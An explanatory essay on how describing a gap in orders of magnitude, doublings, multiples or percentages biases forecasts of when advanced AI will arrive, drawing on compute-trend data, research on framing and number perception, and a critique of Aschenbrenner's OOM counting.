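# How Describing Gaps in Orders of Magnitude Biases Judgments About When Advanced AI Will Arrive

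## One gap, several descriptions, and how a gap becomes a date

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a gap of n OOMs is a ratio of 10 to the power n. A quantity three OOMs short of a target has to grow a thousandfold to reach it. Scientists use the unit to compare quantities that vary too widely for subtraction to be useful, such as the masses of stars. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to describe the gap between today's systems and some more advanced system, usually in computing power but sometimes in cost or the length of task a system can complete.

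People in the field call these forecasts AI timelines. Ideally, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. The forecast event is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable work across many fields.

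Any gap has several correct descriptions. A system "four orders of magnitude" short of a target is also "ten thousand times" short of it, and has "0.01 percent" of what the target requires. These descriptions are equivalent, but a reader may judge the target nearer or farther depending on which one they see, and so give the same date a different probability. Knowing what forecasters count and how they convert a gap into a date helps show when that would be a mistake.

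### Counting computation

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. The European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces it, defines this as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which are numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. An addition or a multiplication counts as one. (FLOPS, with a capital S, often means operations per second, which is a speed. Writers mix the two up constantly.)

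Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 5,000 times as many, a gap of 3.7 OOMs.

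On an ordinary ruler with GPT-3 one millimetre from zero, Grok 4 would be five metres from zero. A logarithmic (log) scale makes this range easier to show because equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ is as long as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the later step adds a hundred times as many FLOP. A gap in OOMs is a distance on this scale.

Raw FLOP counts leave out improvements in algorithms, which let a developer get the same performance from less computation. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the increase in training computation that would match a given performance if algorithms had not improved. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the computation used for the largest experiments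 between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Forecasters like OOMs in large part because they turn this multiplication into addition, with 5.5 plus 1.4 making 6.9.

The efficiency multiplier is less well defined than the FLOP count, however. Its value depends on which measure of performance the analyst picks, as *Training Compute Thresholds* notes. It can also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm uses computation C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. If f rises with C, an improvement worth a factor of three in a small experiment may be worth far more in a large one, and no single number converts FLOP into effective compute. A figure such as "four OOMs of effective compute" therefore needs a note giving the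 performance measure and the size of the run.

### From a gap to a date

Suppose a quantity stands at Q today, the target is T, and the quantity multiplies by g every year. After t years it has reached Q × gᵗ. Setting that equal to T and taking base-10 logarithms of both sides gives

**years to the target = log₁₀(T/Q) ÷ log₁₀(g) = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year**

With both numbers in hand, says *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finding the date of AGI is "a matter of simple division".

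The growth rate, like the gap, can be described in several ways. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026, gives the growth in training computation for frontier language models since 2020 in three equivalent forms: fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 OOMs a year.

A 10,000-fold gap can be described as 4 OOMs, as 13.3 doublings (2 to the power 13.3 is about 10,000), or as a system having 0.01 percent of what the target requires. At fivefold yearly growth, the quantity gains 0.699 OOMs a year, so closing the gap takes 4 divided by 0.699, or 5.7 years. At twofold yearly growth, it gains 0.301 OOMs a year, and closing the gap takes 13.3 years, one for each doubling. A gap of this size is realistic, since by Epoch AI's count, training computation along the trend for the top five models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

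The gap and the growth rate must be measured in the same unit. If training computation grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple the value of each FLOP every year (the figure in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*), effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 OOMs. A gap of 4 OOMs in effective compute then takes 3.4 years to close, while a gap of 4 OOMs in raw FLOP takes 5.7. A reader who sees only "four OOMs" cannot tell which gap is meant.

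### What has to hold for the division to work

Turning a gap into a date requires an accurate target, which here is the computation AGI needs. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody has measured this, and forecasters have to guess. In the 2020 Biological Anchors forecast, for instance, Ajeya Cotra based her guess on the computation in a human brain. Sarma and colleagues object that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that no one has demonstrated the assumed step from brain-equivalent computation to AGI. If the true requirement is ten times the assumed one, the gap widens by one OOM, which adds 1.4 years if computation grows fivefold a year and 3.3 years if it grows twofold.

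The 5.7-year estimate assumes that training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, which have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, and that on current trends frontier systems will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year, and the 5.7 years would become 7.2. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the top laboratories have already been expanding faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Once they hold much of that stock, Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend more directly on total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training computation slowed to that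 rate immediately, closing the gap would take ten years.

Growth could also speed up. Sarma and colleagues describe models with a feedback loop, in which AI systems accelerate AI research and so shorten the time needed to close the rest of the gap. When the growth rate changes, a forecaster can't divide the gap by a single rate and must instead add up the OOMs gained each year until they equal the gap. For example, if growth is fivefold a year for two years and then slows to 2.5-fold a year, covering 4 OOMs takes about eight and a half years.

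The measured quantity must also be what limits progress. More computation does not help if the bottleneck is data or an idea nobody has had yet. Sarma and colleagues note that the level of an input does not determine the level of capability, and Grok 4 is an example. xAI pretrained it on more data than any model before it, yet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. If so, raw FLOP was the wrong measure, and effective compute might still be the right one. But analysts infer effective compute from performance, so they can always conclude afterward that a disappointing model had less of it than its size suggested.

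### When a difference in description becomes a bias

A framing effect is usually defined as a systematic difference in decisions caused by equivalent descriptions of the same problem (Sher and McKenzie, *Framing Effects*). In one experiment they cite, people rated beef more highly when its label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat". Such results violate description invariance, the rule that the same problem should get the same evaluation however someone words it. Wording can also affect probability judgments. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) presents evidence that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that the judged probability rises when the description spells out the ways the event could happen.

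Anchoring occurs when a number already in mind pulls a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it had stopped at 65. The wording of a problem can also supply the starting value. Writers can describe the same 10,000-fold gap as 4 orders of magnitude, 13.3 doublings, a factor of 10,000, or 0.01 percent of the target.

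*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, over the long run, the things given a probability of 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. If only 70 percent of them happen, the forecaster is overconfident. For unknown quantities, including dates, a forecaster is calibrated if the true value falls inside the stated ranges as often as the forecaster said it would. In most of the studies the paper reviewed, between 20 and 50 percent of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent.

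Researchers cannot yet use calibration to settle much about AGI dates. Measuring calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and AGI, as Sarma and colleagues point out, is a one-time event that has not happened. But researchers can check today whether a forecaster gives the same answer when the same question is worded differently.

But responding differently to two descriptions of the same thing isn't always an error. Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, and information equivalent if a listener also learns nothing from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers tend to mention what they find notable. They are more likely to mention a research team's success rate if its record impresses them than if they consider the team weak, even when the figures are identical. A listener therefore has some reason to think better of a team described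 by its successes.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*. Participants read either that girls do just as well as boys at maths or that boys do just as well as girls, then said which group was naturally more skilled. Among those who did not name these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77 percent chose boys after the first wording and 35 percent after the second. Participants who scored higher on a separate test of reading implied meanings were more likely to show the effect. So a framing effect can come from competent reading, even when it leads to a bad conclusion.

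The same could happen with AI forecasts. A writer who chooses "four orders of magnitude" over "0.01 percent of the way" probably thinks the quantity multiplies steadily. A reader who knows nothing about the growth rate has some reason to infer this and expect an earlier date. "5.7 years" is not equivalent to "four OOMs", because it already assumes a growth rate.

A fair test therefore has to supply the growth rate. One group of forecasters might read that a quantity is exactly 4 OOMs short of a target and grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, while another reads that it is exactly 10,000-fold short and grows fivefold a year. Both groups then give the probability that it reaches the target by the end of 2032. If their answers differ systematically, the wording has biased the forecasts, since the evidence is the same. The word "exactly" matters because people use orders of magnitude loosely. "About four"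 can mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5, which would take between 5.0 and 6.4 years to close at fivefold growth. The test would detect an inconsistency between the groups but would not show which group's probability was more accurate.

### Neither scale is neutral

It is tempting to treat one description as the plain fact and the others as spin. People who think in logarithms may suspect that "0.01 percent" is there to make the target look absurdly remote, and people who do not may suspect that "four OOMs" is there to make a colossal number look small. Which description misleads depends on how the quantity grows and on what the reader wants to know. Here is the 10,000-fold gap as it closes at fivefold yearly growth:

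| Years elapsed | OOMs left | Share of the target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 2.9 | 2 | 1% |
| 4.3 | 1 | 10% |
| 5.7 | 0 | 100% |

Halfway through the wait, the system has 1 percent of what it needs, so anyone who judged progress by the percentage would think it had barely begun. The OOM column, by contrast, falls at a constant rate. For a quantity that grows by steady multiplication, the log distance is therefore the better guide to how much time is left.

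If the quantity instead grows by a fixed amount each year, like the cumulative output of a factory that never expands, the first three OOMs take about a tenth of the time and the last one takes the rest. "Only one OOM left" would then be badly misleading, and the percentage would be right. A writer who describes a gap in OOMs and lets the reader treat them as equal steps in time is claiming that the quantity grows exponentially, and that claim needs its own evidence.

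The plain ratio is the right one to use when asking whether anyone could afford a training run today. If a run costs $100 million, one with 10,000 times the computation costs $1 trillion at the same prices. That figure is too high for a run 5.7 years away, because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than the computation. At that pace, the run would cost about 1,300 times as much as today's, or $130 billion, which is hard to guess from "four OOMs".

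## How people judge very large numbers and the units they come in

Converting "four OOMs" to $130 billion takes arithmetic that few people do as they read. Most go by an impression of how large the numbers are. Psychologists have studied these impressions for millions, billions and trillions, and found that people's mistakes follow a pattern.

### Where people put one million

The usual test is the number-line task. A researcher labels the two ends of a line and asks people to mark where another number belongs. On a line from one thousand to one billion, one million belongs a tenth of one percent of the way along, which is a fifth of a millimetre from the left end of a 20-centimetre line.

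Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) gave American adults this task in two experiments, with samples that the magazine Nautilus describes as not huge. About half of the participants placed the numbers linearly, as they should. Nearly all the others put one million about halfway between one thousand and one billion. (Nautilus gives the size of this group as about 35 percent, which is somewhat less than "nearly all the others" would suggest.)

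The people who put one million halfway along the line spaced numbers evenly within each half, so they put 500 million midway between one million and one billion. They were not using a log scale, although one million also belongs halfway on a log scale, three OOMs above one thousand and three below one billion. The table gives the positions of several numbers under each method, as a share of the line's length.

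| Number | Linear | Logarithmic | Even spacing within each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thousand | 0.05% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 67% | 50% |
| 100 million | 10% | 83% | 55% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who place numbers as shown in the last column seem to treat "thousand, million, billion, trillion" as a list with equal steps. They compare numbers well when both share a label, as 2 million and 800 million do. But many saw almost no difference between 980 million and 2 billion, although the second is about twice the first. On a scale with equal steps between labels, both numbers fall right next to the billion mark. Writing out all the zeros doesn't help, according to Nautilus, and Landy's unpublished work suggests that powers of ten can confuse people even more.

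The habit may also be more common than the first experiments implied. Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar (2017), in *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found that the estimates of most or all participants, including accurate ones, had breaks near the boundaries between number words. Accurate participants exaggerated differences within a category, such as the millions, while inaccurate ones moved their answers toward the category's centre.

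Landy, Silbert and Goldin also asked the same people to evaluate imaginary geopolitical situations. Those who had put one million near the halfway mark tended to rate largely ineffective strategies more favourably than those who had placed it linearly. This would be expected if a billion feels like a single step up from a million. A measure that deals with a few million of something would then seem to solve a sizeable part of a problem of a few billion, when it solves only about a thousandth of it. However, this evidence is correlational, and a general weakness with numbers could explain both mistakes.

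The same misjudgment could distort a reader's view of progress across OOMs. Suppose a quantity grows from one million to one billion, multiplying at a steady rate. It reaches 10 million after the first OOM and 100 million after the second, with one of the three OOMs left. Someone who spaces numbers evenly within each label would have seen it move only from 50 percent of the line to 55. This person would overestimate how much of the target the system has at the start, and near the end would overestimate how long the rest will take. This is a prediction from where participants placed numbers on the line, since nobody in these experiments judged AI progress.

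It applies most directly to quantities people give in words, such as the dollar cost of a training run. Training computation has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and hardly anyone uses number words for quantities that large. Readers see exponents instead, which cause a different problem.

### Compressed and linear number lines

Psychologists call a person's sense of number compressed if the same gap seems smaller between larger numbers. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that $2 and $4 seem farther apart than $1,002 and $1,004.

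When placing numbers on a line, young children tend to squeeze the larger ones together, while most adults place familiar numbers linearly. Schooling appears to make placement more linear. *Money counts* describes research with the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people whose language has very few number words. Those with only a few years of education placed numbers spoken in Portuguese logarithmically, and those with more education placed them linearly. Adults elsewhere also tend to compress larger numbers when the line covers an enormous range, though usually less than a log scale would.

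People's placements of numbers on a line can look logarithmic even if they don't think in logarithms. In *Straightening Up*, Matthews and Chesney (2011) asked 67 undergraduates to place ordinary numbers, such as 4,960 and 18,390, on a line. They made its right-hand end hard to interpret by labelling it 0.999 × 10^4.5, which is about 31,600. Nobody in their pilot studies worked this out, and most assumed it was roughly 10,000. The undergraduates spread the numbers below 10,000 over too much of the line and squeezed the rest in at the end. A logarithmic curve fitted their answers about as well as a straight line.

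Matthews and Chesney then showed participants a single slide with 16,000 marked at its proper place, near the middle, and placements became almost perfectly linear. Placements were also linear when both the ends and the numbers to be placed were written as exponents, so the errors came from mixing the two notations. Fractional exponents are unusually hard to read, and 10²⁶ is easier. But someone who sees a target written in exponents and today's system described in words could make a similar mistake, and a single reference point might correct it.

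Researchers still disagree about what number-line tasks measure. Some think that people solve them by judging proportions, in which case their marks would reveal little about how they represent numbers. *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation* (Qin, Kim and Opfer, 2024), a systematic review, supports the older account, in which people shift from a logarithmic to a linear sense of number.

Accuracy on the number-line task has some connection to estimates outside the laboratory. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024) asked German speakers to estimate the populations of countries and scored each error in OOMs, as the absolute value of log₁₀(estimate ÷ actual). In the first experiment, with 286 people, the typical error was 0.36 OOMs, or a factor of 2.3. People who did better on the number line made smaller errors, but the link was modest. An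 increase of one standard deviation in number-line accuracy went with an increase of 0.09 standard deviations in estimation accuracy. The link appeared again in a second experiment, with 592 people, after allowing for how much they had engaged with the subject.

### The unit effect

The choice of unit affects judgment even when the numbers are small. In *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*, Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts (2011) showed that a difference looks larger when it is given in smaller units, and therefore as a larger number, which they call the unit effect. A nine-year warranty is 29 percent longer than a seven-year one, whether the lengths are given in years or in months (108 and 84). Yet people comparing two dishwashers rated the difference as bigger and more meaningful when they saw it in months.

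Pandelaere (2011) describes the other experiments in *Fooled by numbers*. In one, people chose between home cinema systems whose quality ratings ran either from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 1,000. The best system cost €50 more than the cheapest and scored half a point higher on the short scale, or 50 points higher on the long one. About 16 percent chose it with the short scale and 45 percent with the long one. In another, students picked a free snack after hearing how much energy an apple and a candy bar contained. More of them took the apple when the figures were in kilojoules (247 against 1,029) than in kilocalories (59 against 246).

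Briers and colleagues explain the effect by saying that people focus on the number and neglect the unit. In support, they found that people were more willing to pay for a delivery that came "31 days sooner" than for one that came "one month sooner", but not if they had just been reminded of both units by judging various lengths of time in days and months. Pandelaere points out that this reminder only removed the difference between the groups, so the experiment did not show which unit people ended up thinking in.

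Later work has found the effect elsewhere. In *Is bigger always better?*, Cadario, Parguel and Benoit-Moreau (2016) replicated it with carbon emissions in car advertisements. In *Framing attributes in similarity judgments and intertemporal choices*, Stevens, Goh and Cully (2021) asked students whether pairs of amounts, such as 11 and 13 dollars, were similar. In their first sample, of 112 students, those who saw the amounts in dollars called 57 percent of the pairs similar, while those who saw the same amounts in cents called 44 percent similar.

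An OOM is a large unit, so it produces small numbers. Suppose one AI system is 3 OOMs short of a target and another is 4 OOMs short:

| Description | First system | Second system | Difference | Ratio of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOMs | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Doublings | 10.0 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| Times | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10 |

One OOM is always 3.32 doublings, just as one year is always 12 months. The unit effect therefore predicts that the two systems will seem farther apart when their difference is given in doublings. The gap between a system and its target is also a difference, so "10 doublings" should look like a longer way to go than "3 OOMs".

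The effect of "1,000 times" is harder to predict because converting OOMs to multiples changes the ratio between the two numbers as well as their size, and the experiments on warranties and snacks kept that ratio fixed. But people respond to ratios too, so both changes should make the gap look larger. A gap of 3 OOMs should therefore look smallest, 10 doublings larger and 1,000 times largest. If readers take a larger-looking gap to mean a later date, they should expect the target soonest when they read about OOMs.

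This prediction may not hold for readers of AI forecasts, who often see one gap by itself. Schley, Lembregts and Peters (2017), in *The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect*, found that the effect was weaker when people saw the options in turn than when they saw them together. The effect can even reverse when people see only one option. Herberz, Brosch and Hahnel (2020), in *Kilo what?*, cite an experiment in which people preferred a phone with a 2-year warranty to one with a 720-day warranty when they judged each phone alone, but had the opposite preference when they could compare phones.

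Herberz and colleagues think familiarity with a unit matters more than the size of the number. In three experiments with 497 people, they compared fuel consumption in litres, the usual unit for their participants, with kilowatt-hours, which give larger numbers, and gallons, which give smaller ones. People were about 25 percent more sensitive to differences in consumption when it was given in litres than in either of the other units. The researchers suspect that some earlier demonstrations of the unit effect confused small units with unfamiliar ones. On their account, the effect of describing a gap in OOMs depends on whether the reader has a feel for an OOM. If not, "3 OOMs" may leave only a vague impression, which nearby words and comparisons can easily change.

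Units also affect how exact a figure sounds. Zhang and Schwarz (2012, *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*) found that people consider an estimate more precise, and have more confidence in it, when it is given in finer units. Restating a rough estimate of "about three OOMs" as "ten doublings" could therefore make it sound like a measurement.

### Budgets in billions and in dollars per person

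Larger numbers do not always make people more sensitive to differences, as people's trouble with government budgets shows. In *Too Big to Comprehend?* (2019), participants' support for spending bills did not depend on whether the cost was $718 million or $718 billion, a difference of three orders of magnitude.

Boyce-Jacino and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments on how people judge large numbers, with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The first took place in March 2020. Its 392 participants rated, from 0 to 100, how well a COVID-19 relief measure would address the economic damage. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about a payment of either $1,200 or $24,000 to each person. In both cases the larger amount was 20 times the smaller, but it raised the average rating by about 36 points for individual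 payments and only about 10 points for national packages.

Boyce-Jacino and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions were not equivalent, because the national packages covered much more than payments to individuals. But if people judged amounts on a log scale, a twentyfold increase should have had the same effect in both. The results suggest that people compress very large numbers even more than a logarithm does. Chapman, one of the researchers, told Carnegie Mellon University that the representation is "more curved than a log function".

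In the next experiment, 401 people learned the costs of eight government programmes under time pressure and then ranked them from memory. They were paid for accuracy. Half saw national costs and half saw costs per person, so a $3 billion programme was shown as $10. People who saw national costs put an average of 17.9 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order, compared with 19.2 for those who saw costs per person and 14 expected from guessing.

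The improvement might have occurred because dollars per person are more familiar than billions. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 399 people and an unfamiliar unit, the estimated $20 million cost of the materials in the US Capitol dome. A $1 billion programme cost 50 domes. The dome group ordered 19.9 pairs correctly, compared with 18.3 for the group shown national costs. Smaller numbers seem to help people tell amounts apart even when the unit is unfamiliar.

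In a final experiment, also with 399 people, each person chose which of two programmes to fund. Half of the pairs differed only in price. Across all the pairs, people chose the cheaper programme 69 percent of the time when costs were given per person and 63 percent when they were given for the whole country. These effects are reliable but small, and people still made many mistakes after rescaling.

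The budget results seem to contradict the unit effect, because in them smaller numbers made people more sensitive. Both can be right if larger numbers increase sensitivity only while people can still tell them apart. The unit-effect experiments mostly used numbers up to about a thousand, while the budgets began in the hundreds of millions. For AI, this would mean that "1,000 times" makes a gap look bigger than "3 OOMs" does, but "a trillion times" hardly looks bigger than "a billion times". Readers might see the difference between those two gaps more easily if they were written as 12 OOMs and 9 OOMs.

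OOMs work differently from dollars per person. Dividing every budget by the population preserves the ratios between them, so a programme that costs ten times as much in total also costs ten times as much per person. Counting in OOMs turns that tenfold ratio into a difference of one. Counting in training runs of a known size, such as Grok 4's, would be closer to using dollars per person.

### Earthquake magnitude

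Many people know earthquake magnitude, a logarithmic unit, from the news. Each step up in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion and about 32 times as much energy. A magnitude 8 earthquake therefore has 100 times the ground motion of a magnitude 6 and releases about 1,000 times the energy, though the number 8 is only a third larger than 6.

Johnston (1990), in *An earthquake strength scale for the media and the public*, published by the US Geological Survey, admits that seismologists explain the magnitude scale badly. He reports three complaints that a local engineer, E. P. Hailey, raised shortly after the Loma Prieta earthquake. Most people don't realise that the scale is not linear. Of those who do, very few understand the factors of 10 and 32. Even people who understand both have trouble relating a given magnitude to anything they know. These are an engineer's observations, not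 survey results, but Johnston took them seriously enough to devise a new scale.

All three problems have counterparts in AI forecasts. A reader may think four OOMs is twice as much as two, when the ratio is a hundred times larger. A reader who understands the scale may still not know what the forecaster is counting. A given advance in AI covers different numbers of OOMs in raw FLOP and in effective compute, just as one step of earthquake magnitude is one OOM of ground motion and 1.5 OOMs of energy. Even a reader who understands both the scale and the unit may have no idea what a system with 10,000 times the computation would be like.

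### Lay readers and experts

Most of this evidence comes from students, consumers and online volunteers, and specialists may do better with the quantities they handle every day. Priyamvada Natarajan, an astronomer at Yale, told Nautilus that she probably has a better sense of a solar mass than of an ounce. Jeff Karp, who does nanoscale research, compared working at extreme sizes to immersion in a new language. These remarks are anecdotal, but they fit the finding of Herberz and colleagues that people judge best in the units they know. An AI forecaster who has plotted training runs for years may well have a feel for one OOM that most readers lack.

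General skill with numbers does not reliably protect people from these biases. In the budget experiments, more numerate people ranked the programmes more accurately. But Cadario and colleagues found that highly numerate people may be more prone to the unit effect, perhaps because they pay more attention to the numbers they are shown.

Practice with a particular scale looks more promising. *Dealing with Big Numbers* tested an exercise that led people step by step from familiar sizes to very large ones, and it improved their estimates of time and distance. The mathematician Steven Strogatz uses a quicker method, comparing a million seconds, which is nearly 12 days, with a billion seconds, which is almost 32 years. He told Nautilus that everybody understands the difference when he puts it that way, and doubted that "three orders of magnitude" would make the same impression.

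## Words that make a gap sound near or far in writing about AI

A reader with no feel for an order of magnitude must rely on the words around it. A writer who says "only four OOMs to go" treats four as a small number, while one who says "still four OOMs short" treats it as large, or at least as more than should remain by now. "Just four" means much the same as "only four", while "as much as four" implies that the reader would have guessed fewer. The gap, the growth rate and the date are the same in every version, but the writer has compared the gap with some other amount, often without saying what it is.

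### Experiments on evaluative words

Describing a number as high or low can change how people react to it, even when they can see the number itself. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews a study in which people read that 2 out of 1,000 patients had complications after a medical procedure. They rated the complications as worse when the text called this a "high risk" than when it called it a "low risk".

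"More than" and "less than" can have a similar effect. Karl Halvor Teigen, a psychologist at the University of Oslo, gives the example of a product that costs between $100 and $150, which sounds expensive if described as "more than $100" and affordable if described as "less than $150". Hohle and Teigen tested this with a forecast about a melting glacier. Participants read that its chance of shrinking to half its size was either "over 30%" or "under 50%", both of which are true of a 40% chance. When asked why, those who read "over 30%" mostly gave reasons for melting, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting might slow down.

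If a gap is between 3 and 4 OOMs, "more than three OOMs to go" should make the target sound far away and "less than four" should make it sound near. "Less than four" probably reveals more about the writer's opinion. In three studies reported in *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009), people generally used lower bounds more often than upper bounds and thought them more appropriate. "More than three" may therefore be the default, whereas people tend to choose "less than" for amounts they can see as small.

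Words such as "few" and "a few" direct attention to different things. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* gives Moxey and Sanford's example of a crash. A listener who hears that "a few passengers were killed" thinks of the dead, so it is natural to add that this is a terrible thing. After "few passengers were killed", the listener thinks of the survivors, and it is natural to add that this is a good thing. Sanford and colleagues found that only 21 percent of English continuations after negative words like "few" referred to the group the sentence literally described. *Anaphoric Reference to Quantified Expressions in Swedish* describes a similar experiment, in which people judged continuations about that group more plausible after every positive word, and continuations about the rest more plausible after every negative one. By the same logic, "a few OOMs remain" should make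 readers think of the OOMs still to come, and "few OOMs remain" of those already covered.

What counts as "many" also depends on what someone is used to. Someone might call ten lions "many" but not use the word for ants until there were 10,000. *If so many are "few," how few are "many"?* reports two experiments in which training shifted what people meant by one of these words, and the shift carried over to the other, unpractised word. A forecaster who spends the day with charts covering 15 OOMs may sincerely call five OOMs "few", while a reader who converts them to a factor of 100,000 would not.

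Attribute framing, in which a writer describes either a share or its complement, produces the effect already seen with beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". If a system starts four OOMs short of a target and gains three of them, the share it has rises from 0.01 percent to 10 percent, while the share it lacks falls from 99.99 percent to 90 percent. Reporting only the missing share can make this thousandfold increase look like almost nothing.

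Words for probability also push people's judgments in one direction or the other. Teigen and Brun asked participants whether a patient should try a new migraine treatment. Nearly all said yes when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when this was "quite uncertain", although Teigen puts the probability behind both phrases at roughly 30 to 35 percent. When participants were given the probability as a number, 58 percent recommended the treatment.

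Wording can affect how people judge a forecaster afterwards. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, describes two imaginary forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the people asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a different group learned that the price had reached $20, two-thirds thought the first had been more right. Similarly, if AGI arrives by some date, a forecaster who called that "possible" might get more credit than one who gave it a higher probability in a doubtful tone.

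"Can" and "could" also often describe the top of a range. In one set of studies, participants saw test results for batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They completed "the battery *will* last" with 1.5 hours and "the battery *can* last" with 3.5 hours, even when as few as 5 to 10 percent of the batteries had lasted that long. So a forecaster who expects growth of 3 to 6 OOMs can naturally write "could grow by six OOMs" to mean the top of the range, and a reader may take it as the forecast.

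None of these experiments involved AI or gaps in computing power. Applying their results to "only four OOMs" is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, since the effects appear with prices, medical risks and melting ice.

### Aschenbrenner's count of the OOMs

The best-known argument for an early date that relies on orders of magnitude is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he means by AGI.

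Aschenbrenner starts by estimating that raw training computation grew 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He estimates that better algorithms added another 1 to 2 OOMs. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he thinks another 2 OOMs of raw computation are very likely and 3 are plausible, with the third requiring a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more.

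| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4, in OOMs | GPT-4 to end of 2027, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6 |

His best guess for the second period is about 5 OOMs, which he also writes as "~100,000x". This is roughly the size of the first jump, so he expects a similar gain in ability. In his comparison, which he admits is highly imperfect, GPT-2 was about as capable as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student. Another such jump would produce something like a PhD or an expert.

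Raw computation made up most of the first jump, but its contribution to the second is at least half an OOM smaller, and algorithms have to make up the difference. At the low end, the second jump is 1.5 OOMs smaller than the first. The two figures, 3 and 4.5, look fairly close on a list of OOMs, but they differ by a factor of about 30.

The yearly rates can also give different totals. Aschenbrenner counts 0.5 OOMs a year from computation and 0.5 from algorithms, which comes to 4 OOMs over the "four years" he describes. Counting to the end of 2027, nearly five years after GPT-4's release, would bring the total close to his best guess of 5, as would the more expensive cluster.

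Aschenbrenner calls his third source of progress "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers, having it write out its reasoning, and giving it tools. He introduces unhobbling as something to count in OOMs alongside the other two sources, and he cites some conversions. People preferred a small model trained on ratings to one over 100 times larger without that training. Writing out reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems. But he concedes that such gains are hard to put on the same scale as the others, and he leaves them out of his total of 3 to 6 OOMs. He includes them in the forecast as separate "step-changes" that turn a chatbot into something like a remote worker.

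It was right to leave the two conversions out of the count. The first measures which answers people like and the second measures success at mathematics, so adding two OOMs to one OOM would give a total that describes neither. But leaving them out also means that the forecast of AGI by 2027 depends partly on something that isn't counted.

His language consistently makes the target sound near. He writes that AI companies are "racing through the OOMs", whereas Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, was "glacial" at 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. He also says that accepting the forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", where "just" makes an assumption sound small. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised this type of graph. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line means exponential growth, so the reader has to believe that investment and research will keep multiplying,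 and that each further OOM will add as much ability as the last.

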